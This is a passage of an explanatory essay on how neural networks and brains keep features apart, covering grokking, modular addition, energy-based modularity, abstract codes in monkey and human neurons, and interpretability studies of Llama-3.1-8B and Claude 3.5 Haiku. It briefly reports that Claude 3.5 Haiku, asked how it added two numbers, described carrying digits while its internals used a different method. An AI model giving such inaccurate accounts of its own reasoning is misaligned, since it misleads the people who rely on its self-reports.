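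All these networks were small, and their training data was unusually easy to factor. The experimenters had built the factors in, every token contained an output from each factor, and a belief about any factor corresponded exactly to a prediction of its next output. Real text rarely gives such regular evidence of its hidden causes. However, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) found a looser version of the pattern, with overlapping parts, in ten ordinary language models (*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*).

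### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Research on a much simpler kind of network partly explains why gradient descent finds shared patterns early. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied deep linear networks, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Extra layers don't let such a network compute anything new, but they change the order in which it learns.

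In a version of one of their examples, a network receives the name of a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and has to list the item's properties. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. There are twelve true facts, so a network that outputs 0 for every property has a total squared error of 12.

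We can divide what the network has to learn into four distinctions. The first, what all the items have in common, removes 7 units of error. The difference between animals and plants removes 3. Telling the canary from the salmon removes 1, as does telling the oak from the rose. The strength s of a distinction is the square root of the error it removes. (In mathematical terms, these strengths are the singular values of the table of facts.)

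In a network with two layers of weights, the amount learned about a distinction is the product of a weight in each layer, and each weight grows in proportion to the other. Starting from a tiny value ε, it grows like money earning compound interest, at a rate proportional to s. From the solution that Saxe and colleagues derived, the network is halfway to learning a distinction at about

t = ln(s/ε) / (2s)

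With a single layer, each weight moves directly towards its final value, and all the distinctions reach the halfway point at the same time. The table uses ε = 0.000001, with time in units set by the learning rate.

| Distinction | Error removed | Strength (s) | Half learned, two layers | Half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 7 | 2.65 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Animals and plants | 3 | 1.73 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
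| Canary and salmon | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Oak and rose | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |

The two-layer network therefore represents the canary and the salmon simply as animals for a while. Its output for whether a salmon can fly rises from 0 to 0.25, the average for all four items, then to nearly 0.5, the average for the two animals, before falling back to 0. Nothing in its training suggested that salmon fly. The single-layer network never makes this mistake, which Saxe and colleagues compare to young children saying that worms have bones.

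The theory also predicts when a network will learn a category at all. Suppose 1,000 items have 1,600 possible properties, and 40 of the items form a category with 40 typical properties. A typical property belongs to a member of the category with a probability of 60%, while all other pairings of items and properties have a probability of 20%. The category's coherence is

C = ((0.6 − 0.2)² / (0.2 × 0.8)) × (40 × 40) / √(1,000 × 1,600) ≈ 1.26

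A network can detect a category if C is above 1. With 30 items and 30 properties, C would be 0.71, too low for the network to distinguish the category from noise. So the network can discover unlabelled features if enough examples share them.

The theory predicts which distinctions the network learns but not how they are divided among its units. Rotating the internal representation leaves every answer the same, so no single unit has to represent "animal". The last two distinctions also have equal strength, so mixtures of the two are equally valid mathematically.

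*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account to other designs, including attention-based networks, the family that includes transformers. Training can pass near a series of saddle points, where the error is almost flat although better solutions exist. The solution at each saddle needs only a few units, and each is slightly more complex than the last. Training is more likely to follow this path when the weights start small. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that the quickest way out of the first saddle favours weights dominated by a single pattern in the deeper layers.

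The order of learning also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) contrasts ordinary gradient descent with a spectral version, which learns all the distinctions at the same speed. The spectral version finishes learning the weakest ones first, because they need to grow the least.

In the transformers with five hidden processes, the number of dimensions fell below ten and then rose again, as we would expect if the network learned its patterns a few at a time. This only resembles what Saxe and colleagues' equations describe, because those equations apply to linear networks trained with plain gradient descent, while Shai and colleagues trained transformers with a variant called Adam. Learning strong patterns first also doesn't guarantee separate parts, but it produces them here because the strongest patterns in the data are the behaviour of the individual factors.

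### From a memorised table to a rule

Training sometimes goes the other way, from particular cases to a general rule. In grokking, a network gets all its training examples right long before it can handle new ones. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a dial with 23 positions, 15 + 12 is 4, because 27 is 4 more than a full turn. The addition table has 23 × 23 = 529 entries.

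He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network on three quarters of this table and tested it on the rest. By about step 1,000 it had memorised the training sums. It could also do the same sums in reverse order, such as 12 + 15 after training on 15 + 12, because its first layer adds the two numbers' contributions and their order makes no difference. It got all the other test sums wrong at that point, but could do them thousands of steps later.

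By then each unit had weights that rose and fell like a wave around the dial. A unit with frequency ω and starting point φ receives cos(ωx + φ) from the first number and cos(ωy + φ) from the second. The network's units didn't square their inputs, but its accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers made them do so after training, and squaring makes the rule easy to see:

(cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ))² = 2cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × (1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ))

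The last term depends only on the sum of the two numbers. The unit's output weight for each possible answer j follows a matching wave, cos(ωj + 2φ). Multiplying the two waves gives a term proportional to cos(ω(x + y − j)), which is largest when j is the correct answer. The multiplication also gives unwanted terms, which cancel out across units with different starting points.

One frequency alone would not clearly separate the correct answer from the others. With the slowest wave, the correct position on the dial scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.96. Adding all 11 frequencies gives 11 for the correct position and −0.5 for every other. The factor containing x − y also creates smaller false peaks at twice each number. For 15 + 12, these are at 7 and 1 and are half as high as the true peak at 4.

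The network replaced its memorised answers with a rule based on periodic features. It can represent each number by its position on a wave and reuse that position in every sum, whereas people use tens and units.

### Why the rule arrives late

The main cause of the delay seems to involve weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that weight decay acts as a threshold for the periodic structure to form. In the experiment by He and colleagues, each unit of the memorising network already contained waves of mixed frequencies. One frequency in each unit kept growing while weight decay shrank the others, and errors on new sums fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the stronger influence and slowly removed the remaining errors.

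Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain why features go on developing once every training answer is right. Weight decay constantly pulls the network's outputs slightly short of their targets, which leaves a small error for gradient descent to work on. For each pattern in the answers, the fraction left over is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, and Λ measures how easily the network's current features can produce the pattern. With λ = 0.01, the network leaves 1% of the target unfitted for a pattern with Λ = 2 and 50% for one with Λ = 0.02. The largest remaining errors are therefore in the patterns that the features represent worst. In modular addition, these errors strengthen the features that the rule needs, until the network answers new sums correctly.

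According to this theory, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, so halving either one doubles the delay. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this across 7,560 combinations of the two settings, and also with small transformers. Too much weight decay prevented the rule from forming, or even stopped the network from fitting its training examples.

The explanation is incomplete. The derivation follows one pattern at a time and assumes that correcting an error strengthens the corresponding feature. Pracher and colleagues also point out that some linear models with fixed features show the same delay, so the delay alone doesn't prove that features are developing.

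Direct measurements provide better evidence. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) used a modified form of gradient descent to train 20 networks to add modulo 31, where counting returns to 0 after 30. Accuracy on new sums rose from zero to above 90% while the training error varied by less than 8%. At intervals during training, the researchers also fitted a new output layer to the network's internal features, using only the training sums. This layer reached 90% accuracy on new sums more than 3,000 steps before the network did, so the network had formed useful features before its own output layer made good use of them.

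### Why one network factors first and another memorises first

Shai and colleagues' transformers learned the factors within a few hundred steps, without weight decay, while the adding network first learned something close to a lookup table. These results are compatible because the solutions available to gradient descent differed greatly between the two tasks.

One difference is the data. The adding network trained on the same 397 or so sums thousands of times, so memorising each sum reduced its error as much as learning the rule would have. The transformers trained on batches of 25,000 sequences, apparently newly generated each time. With 432 tokens there are more than 10²¹ possible sequences of eight, so memorising earlier sequences would reduce a network's error very little.

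The tasks also differ in how much an incomplete solution helps. A transformer that has learned only one of the five processes predicts better than before, and can add the others later. In modular addition, knowing one of the two numbers leaves all 23 answers equally likely. All the frequencies also have equal weight in the correct answers, so there is no broad distinction to learn first, like the one between animals and plants.

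These differences explain why only the adding network needed weight decay. The table and the rule give the same answers on its training sums, so something other than prediction error has to favour the rule. For the transformers, prediction error was enough, because any solution that didn't generalise kept making errors on new sequences.

He and colleagues also trained their network on all 529 sums, leaving no new ones to test it on. The network still developed periodic features, even though a lookup table would have solved the task perfectly. The frequency that dominated each unit depended on that unit's random starting weights. The network's design may have helped, since its first layer receives the two numbers separately and adds their contributions. If the network had instead received each pair as a single unrelated label, as the transformers received their tokens, it would have had no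 way to work out a sum it hadn't seen.

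## What makes networks and brains keep features apart?

The transformers that tracked five hidden processes represented each process along its own directions in the residual stream, but a single unit could still contribute to all five. So a network can represent the right features and still mix them across its units.

Accuracy alone doesn't keep features apart, because rotating a representation can leave every answer the same. For the program that draws faces, a network could have one unit for the width of the face, x, and one for the size of the smile, y, or it could have units for the mixtures u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. If networks or brains favour the first arrangement, something other than accuracy must explain why.

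### Efficient and sparse codes

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that the senses recode their input to remove redundancy. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so neurons that each responded to one point would carry mostly the same information. Barlow argued that neurons should instead be as independent as possible. If the world consists of independent factors, each neuron might then represent one of them.

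In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested a related idea called sparse coding, in which only a few units are active at once. Their model described small patches of nature photographs as sums of basic patterns. Training minimised the sum of two costs:

error in reproducing the patch + λ × cost of activity

The second term is lowest when most units are inactive, and λ sets its weight. The model learned patterns that looked like short edges, each with its own position and orientation. Many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges like these, though nobody had built edges into the model.

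But sparse activity doesn't always separate factors, since a sparse autoencoder may use a single item for "blue square". In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) report that sparsity constraints failed to separate the factors in their networks, while two other constraints, both based on real neurons, succeeded.

### Why mixing can waste energy

A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Suppose x and y are each either −1 or 1. A unit for either one alone needs a baseline of 1 to avoid negative rates, so it fires at 0 or 2. A unit for the mixture u needs a baseline of 1.41, because u falls to −1.41 when x and y are both −1. If energy is the average squared firing rate and all four combinations of x and y are equally likely, the separate units use 2 each and the mixed units use 3 each.

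Whittington and colleagues prove that representing each factor in its own units uses the least energy if the factors are independent and each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a baseline. In their experiments, simple networks given scrambled mixtures of six factors learned a separate group of units for each factor. Removing any one of the constraints led the units to mix the factors.

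Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, later found that whether the settings are kept apart depends mostly on which extreme combinations can occur, and that independence isn't essential. A mixed unit needs a higher baseline if both settings are sometimes at their lowest together than if they never are. The table compares three collections of faces, with both settings ranging from −1 to 1 in each.

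| Faces in the collection | Energy, separate units | Energy, mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| All four extreme combinations, equally often | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, but width and smile match 90% of the time | 4 | 6 |
| One setting is extreme and the other is always 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the second collection, width and smile are strongly correlated, but separate units use less energy because every extreme combination occurs. In the third, the settings are uncorrelated, but mixing them uses a third less energy. Dorrell and colleagues give an exact test for whether separate units use the least energy, and built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the result.

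They then tried networks that the theory doesn't cover. In one task, a network was shown an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. With non-negative activity and penalties on activity and weights, the network used different units for the two answers. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the training data made individual units mix the two much more. Removing combinations along the diagonal, or making the two answers correlated, had less effect.

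The exact theory assumes that the network reproduces its input perfectly, so one very rare combination can determine whether it keeps features apart. Dorrell and colleagues show that if the network is allowed some error, combinations that are rare enough have no effect.

The theory also depends on each unit's activity being a weighted sum, a requirement missing from one of Whittington and colleagues' theorems, which they have since corrected. Without this requirement, a network can represent u with two units, one that fires when u is positive and one that fires when it is negative, and neither needs a baseline. If x and y are spread evenly between −1 and 1, four such units for u and v use half the energy of the best code that meets the requirement. Four such units for x and y use the same amount, because x² + y² always equals u² + v². Minimizing energy therefore does not favor separate features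 when units respond this way.

The evidence for more realistic networks therefore comes from experiments. Networks with five hidden layers separated the factors when trained under the energy constraints. When the inputs were nonlinear, the factors remained mixed in the early layers and only the later layers separated them.

### Noise and the cost of connections

The noise in real neurons usually grows with their activity. Qian and colleagues trained networks to compute four unrelated functions of four inputs, adding noise to every unit. Noise of constant size left the inputs mixed, but noise that grew with activity led the networks to develop four separate channels.

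They derived the average extra error that noise in one layer causes:

extra error = σ² × Σ w² × |h|^α

Here σ is the strength of the noise, h is a unit's activity, w is the strength of a connection leaving that unit, and the sum covers all such connections. The noise doesn't depend on activity if α is 0, and its size is proportional to activity if α is 2.

In the first collection of faces, constant noise with σ = 0.1 produces a total squared error of 0.02 whether the units are separate or mixed. When the noise is 10% of each unit's activity, the error is 0.04 for separate units and 0.06 for mixed ones, because mixed units have higher baselines. This fits another of Qian and colleagues' findings, that even noise that grew with activity didn't separate the inputs in a linear network whose units could go negative and had no baseline.

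Adding the formula to the training objective as a penalty had the same effect as adding noise. When the task required combining two of the inputs at the end, the network kept all four separate until its last layer. Too much noise made the networks more modular but less accurate.

A penalty on connections can also favour separation, as it did in the evolved networks that classified patterns on an artificial retina, but the effect depends on the form of the penalty. A unit that reads only the width might have one connection of strength 1, while a unit for u has two of strength 0.71. An L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of the strengths, is 1 for the first unit and 1.41 for the second, so it favours the first. An L2 penalty, which is based on the sum of their squares, is 1 for both.

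In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) compared these penalties in a network that learned five calculations at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They removed each connection in turn to see which calculations it affected, then scored how far the important connections specialised in particular calculations. In the deepest of the three blocks they scored, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak L1 penalty and 0.88 with a stronger one. The first block remained much less specialised. An L2 penalty produced larger and less specialised parts.

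The parts could also be recombined. Shi and colleagues extracted the connections for addition and those for multiplication, then fed the sum into the multiplication part to calculate a(a + b). With the stronger penalties, this was at least as accurate as the full network, without retraining. The method still worked without a penalty, but the parts were much larger. The researchers had given each calculation its own outputs, so the network didn't have to learn how to divide the tasks.

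### Features as directions

All these pressures act on individual units or connections, but features can be separate without having units of their own. Suppose an animal is in one of two contexts and either expects a reward or doesn't. Two neurons fire at these rates:

| Context | Reward | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 16 | 10 |
| 1 | no | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | yes | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | no | 4 | 10 |

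Each neuron's activity depends on both the context and whether the animal expects a reward. But A + B is 26 in context 1 and 14 in context 2, whether or not the animal expects a reward, and A − B is 6 when it expects one and −6 when it doesn't, whatever the context.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call such a format abstract. They test for it with a linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates with a threshold. They train the decoder to identify the context in only some conditions, such as those with a reward, and test it on the others. It succeeds if the neurons represent context in the same way regardless of the other variables. If each condition had its own arbitrary pattern, as in a lookup table, a decoder trained on all four conditions could still identify the context, but one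 trained only on rewarded conditions would perform at chance on the others.

### Training on many tasks at once

Having to perform several tasks can produce this format. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd and whether they were greater than 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. After training, a decoder could learn nearly any of these splits from examples of all eight digits, but only the odd-even and large-small splits were in an abstract format.

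The tasks therefore determined which features became abstract, partly because the network's outputs are linear decoders. Training arranges the network's representations of the digits so that one weighted sum separates odd from even and another separates large from small, and no output requires any other split. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023), Johnston and Fusi found more generally that networks that learn several tasks depending on the same underlying variables come to represent those variables abstractly.

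Multitask training can also produce specialised units. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on 20 tasks that drew on skills such as memory and decision-making. Its units formed clusters that specialised in different processes. Whittington and colleagues point out that the units in such networks can't have negative activity, so this constraint may also have contributed to the specialisation.

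A network doesn't need separate parts for tasks that use the same information. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks, each trained on five choice tasks. The networks used largely the same directions of activity for four of the tasks. The fifth task required memory because it presented the options one after another, and for it the networks used directions almost at right angles to the others.

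### Abstract formats in monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues looked for abstract formats in the brains of two monkeys. A monkey held down a button and saw one of four images. Depending on the image, it had to release the button or keep holding it, and correct responses to two of the images earned a drink. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses to all four images changed without warning. The monkey could not tell from a single image which of the two sets of rules, called contexts, applied.

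After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong. But they then did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen under the new rules, so they had inferred that the other rules had changed too.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons, 629 in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the rest in two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Just before each new image, all three areas held abstract representations of the context and of whether the previous trial had been rewarded. Only the two prefrontal areas represented the previous action abstractly, although ordinary decoding could also detect it in the hippocampus.

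After an image appeared in a trial, one of the prefrontal areas still held information about the context, but no longer in an abstract format. A decoder trained on all conditions could identify the context from that area about 90% of the time, but a decoder tested on conditions left out of its training did no better than chance. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the format changes because the monkey has to combine the context with the image to choose a response.

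The format was also related to behaviour. Accuracy in identifying the context in left-out conditions was lower before trials on which the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05, but these drops were not statistically significant. The monkeys may simply have had less information about the context before they made mistakes, rather than the same information in a different format. The ordinary decoding results were about three times as uncertain, and the two measures fell by similar amounts in two of the three areas.

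### Inference in people, and parts shared between tasks

In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex while patients did a task that required inference. The patients had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Only the hippocampus represented several variables in an abstract format at once, and it did so only after patients had learned to make the inferences. The format was similar whether the patients had learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions.

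This links the format to a change in what people could do, which is stronger evidence than finding it only in fully trained animals. It doesn't show that either caused the other, since learning the task could have changed both the behaviour and the neurons.

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, asked whether brains reuse the same representation in different tasks. They trained two monkeys on three tasks:

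- Judge whether a shape is more like a bunny or a T, and look to the upper left or lower right.
- Judge whether it is red or green, and look to the upper right or lower left.
- Judge whether it is red or green, but look to the upper left or lower right.

The third task combines the judgement from the second with the eye movements from the first. The monkeys weren't told when the task changed. Their average accuracy was between 77% and 92%, depending on the monkey and the task.

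The researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five regions, including 480 in the lateral prefrontal cortex. In that area, a decoder trained to identify colour in the second task also worked in the third, starting 65 milliseconds after the shape appeared. The two tasks required different eye movements, so the decoder must have been using colour. A decoder trained on eye movements in the first task also worked in the third, starting at 128 milliseconds. On individual trials of the third task, the colour signal predicted the later signal for the eye movement that task required, but not the signal for the eye movement paired with that colour in the second task.

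These results suggest that the prefrontal cortex performs the third task by connecting two representations that it also uses in other tasks. The signal for eye movements carried over between tasks in all five regions. The signal for colour carried over later and less well in three regions than in the prefrontal cortex. It did not carry over in the striatum, although decoders could identify colour there within a single task.

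Reuse may also be linked to doing a task well. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that better performance was associated with more similar memory representations in the medial prefrontal cortex, though not in the posterior parietal cortex.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Most neurons in these experiments didn't represent just one feature. Bernardi and colleagues rarely found a neuron that responded to only one variable, and Tafazoli and colleagues found neurons that responded to several variables in all five regions. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity.

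Some mixed neurons, such as A and B, add up the effects of separate variables. Others respond to particular combinations of variables, which makes them more like entries in a lookup table. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued that these combination-specific neurons make behaviour more flexible. Suppose the animal should press a lever if it expects a reward in context 1 or expects none in context 2. No weighted sum of A and B can separate these two conditions from the other two. A third neuron, C, can separate them by itself if it fires at 12 in these two conditions and at 8 in the others.

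Neuron C doesn't prevent the population from having an abstract format. Suppose a decoder learns to identify the context from the rewarded conditions alone. The three neurons fire at 16, 10 and 12 in context 1, and at 10, 4 and 8 in context 2. If the decoder weights each neuron by the difference between the contexts, it calculates

6A + 6B + 4C

This gives totals of 204 for context 1 and 116 for context 2, so the decoder's threshold is halfway between them, at 160. Without a reward, the totals are 188 and 132, so the decoder still identifies both contexts correctly. The same three neurons therefore let the decoder generalise and let the animal respond to combinations.

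This works only if the response to combinations isn't too strong. If neuron C fired at 15 and 5 instead of 12 and 8, its weight would be 10 and the threshold would be 220. Without a reward, the totals would be 206 for context 1 and 234 for context 2, so the decoder would get both wrong.

The monkeys' neurons combined the two properties in this way. If the eight conditions in Bernardi and colleagues' experiment were arranged like the corners of a cube, with one direction each for context, reward and action, a linear decoder could perfectly separate only 7 of the 35 possible splits into two equal groups. In the recordings, decoders did better than chance on nearly all 35. Their average accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.75 before the image appeared and about 0.88 afterwards, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy was clearly higher than in simulated populations that generalised equally well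 but represented the three variables completely separately.

Other recordings are consistent with this. Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020), in *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, found that one population of prefrontal neurons in monkeys represented what the animal was remembering and what movement it was preparing along nearly independent directions. In Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, people chased prey and avoided a predator in a video game. Individual hippocampal neurons responded to mixtures of where the player was looking and the positions of the player, prey and predator, but the population as a whole represented these variables in a format that allowed generalisation.

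Neurons may mix variables to save energy as well as to gain flexibility. Dorrell and colleagues' theory predicts that they will do so if some extreme combinations of the variables never occur. The researchers use this to explain two experiments on grid cells, which fire when an animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced places. In one experiment, the rewards stayed in fixed places all day, and the cells' firing patterns shifted towards them, mixing position with reward. In the other, the animals spent some periods looking for randomly placed rewards, and the cells continued to represent position alone. Networks trained on similar tasks mixed the two variables only when every room had its rewards in fixed places. But the theory came after the experiments, so a better test would be to add a few sessions with random rewards and see whether the mixed cells separate the two variables again.

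Some units that seem to mix features may represent only one. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to keep track of three objects, and each of its units represented a single object. The objects' positions were correlated, so when the researchers left the third object out of their analysis, the units that represented it seemed to respond to a mixture of the other two. An experimenter who doesn't know every variable an animal is tracking could make the same mistake.

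### Do animals need the abstract format?

An abstract format in the brain shows that a decoder could generalise from the neurons' activity, but not that the animal relies on that format. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that a monkey could have solved their task using a large lookup table of possible trial sequences. The recordings began only after the monkeys had mastered the task, so they already knew the conditions left out of a decoder's training, and the experiment didn't test how they would respond to a new combination. The digit-reading network didn't need an abstract format to make a split readable either, since decoders could learn nearly all 35 splits from it and only two were abstract.

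Causal evidence from brain damage suggests that the hippocampus is necessary for some kinds of inference. According to *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, rodents with hippocampal damage can usually remember that A goes with B and that B goes with C, but have trouble inferring that A is related to C. People with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas have similar difficulties. But damage removes the information and the neurons along with the format in which the information was represented, so it can't show which of these the animal needed.

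A direct test would have to change the format while preserving the information. In the three-neuron example, an experimenter could do this by strengthening neuron C's response to combinations. Every condition would still have a distinct pattern, but a decoder trained only on rewarded conditions would fail on the others. If the animal could still handle new combinations after this change, it wouldn't need the abstract format for that.

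## Do current AI models decompose problems or look up answers?

Researchers have found that language models both decompose problems and look up answers, sometimes within a single calculation. They found this using their ability to read and change every unit in an artificial network, which nobody can do in a living brain.

### How researchers look for features

A probe is a small decoder that researchers train to read some property, such as which day of the week a sentence mentions, from a network's internal state. If the probe works on new sentences, the internal state contains that information, but the network may not use it.

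Unlike a probe, which finds only what researchers look for, a sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody thought of. Researchers read the text that activates each item in its dictionary and guess what the item stands for. The guess may be wrong, and a second autoencoder trained on the same model may find different items.

Researchers test what a network uses by intervening, or changing part of its internal state and checking the output. If they replace the part that seems to represent Friday with the one for Monday, and the answer changes to match, the network relies on something in that part. Interventions can mislead, though. A very strong change may create a state that the network never reaches by itself, and changing a part the network uses may have no effect because the network has another route to the same answer.

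In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, answers questions such as "what day is three days after Friday?" Probes can find the seven days arranged in a circle inside the model, but the model doesn't use the circle to calculate the answer. It combines the day and the number in layer 18, at the last token of the question, where probes couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25. Probes alone would have misled the researchers by suggesting that the model moves three places around the circle.

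### More features than units

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues explored a possible explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving the features partly overlapping directions.

Suppose a network uses two units to store three features, A, B and C, as directions 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is how far the network's state extends along that feature's direction.

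| Active features | State of the two units | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer ignores negative readings, it identifies the right features when one or two are active. When all three are active, they cancel out, leaving the same state as when none is active. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

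Researchers have since applied the idea to large models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The days of the week lie on a circle, so not every feature is a single direction. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) points out that superposition concerns how features share dimensions, not whether a network's calculations can be disrupted separately. A unit that responds to many things is therefore poor evidence against decomposition.

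### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that uses features from the dictionary in place of many of the original model's units. They traced which features affected which others, then tested the main steps by changing features in the original model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, using features for adding something near 57 and for adding something near 36 to something near 60. These lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

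The second path uses the same 10 × 10 lookup table of single digits that Levesque put in his pamphlet. But the model doesn't carry digits from column to column, as one would when following the pamphlet, because the estimate of size makes that unnecessary.

A simple program shows how much this split can reduce the number of table entries needed. A complete table for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. The program instead sorts the numbers into 20 blocks of five and treats each number as the middle of its block, which is at most 2 away. A table with 20 × 20 = 400 entries then gives every sum to within 4. A second table, with 10 × 10 = 100 entries, uses the last digits of the two numbers to give the last digit of their sum. Different sums with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only one can be within 4 of the estimate. For 36 + 59, the program estimates 37 + 57 = 94,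 finds that the last digit is 5, and answers 95. The two tables have 500 entries in total instead of 10,000, and the program still only looks up values and combines them.

The model also reuses its table across tasks, whereas a complete lookup table would need separate entries for sums, astronomical measurements and citations. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. The same feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes are counted from 1959, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

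Learning how the model works requires looking inside it, because its own explanation can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had added the numbers, its output described the method people are taught, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The researchers found a different method inside the model.

### One adding mechanism for numbers and months

Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions with the same mechanism it uses to add numbers. When asked which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units, about 0.2% of those in one part of layer 18. The model uses the same 28 units for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours.

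The units fall into groups, and each group computes the remainder after dividing the sum by a particular number. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which describes the same research, the model solves these smaller problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, the remainders are 0 after dividing by 2, 4 after dividing by 5, and 4 after dividing by 10. Sums of 4 and 24 would leave the same remainders, but the model also represents remainders for 20, 50 and 100, which can distinguish them from 14. The small networks that learned modular addition also used periodic features, with periods that matched the task. Llama instead uses periods that suit decimal numbers, even when the question is about a cycle of seven days or twelve months.

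Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an unrelated sum. If the model answers "six months after August" by adding 8 + 6, copying from that question should make it answer 14. Across many such questions, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. When the model had answered the original question with the wrong month, copying still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the error often came from converting the sum into a month.

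In another test, the researchers set the remainders directly and the answers changed as predicted, but they had to make the signals ten times stronger than normal, so Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete.

### Parts that can be exchanged

Arithmetic might be a special case, since digits already divide each number into parts. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could separately exchange the features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word and the language. When they exchanged the operation features for synonym features taken from an English question, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in all three languages, and exchanging the language features changed only the language of the answer.

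This is stronger evidence for separate parts than a successful probe, because each exchange changed one aspect of the answer and preserved the rest. The separation wasn't perfect. The synonym features had to be set to six times their normal strength, and English had more direct connections to the output than the other languages.

Other answers combine several steps with a shortcut. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the output depended on the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one. A model can store a fact as an association and also be able to derive it in steps.

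The researchers describe these cases as successes. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes decomposes problems, but not how often.

### Abstract formats in language models

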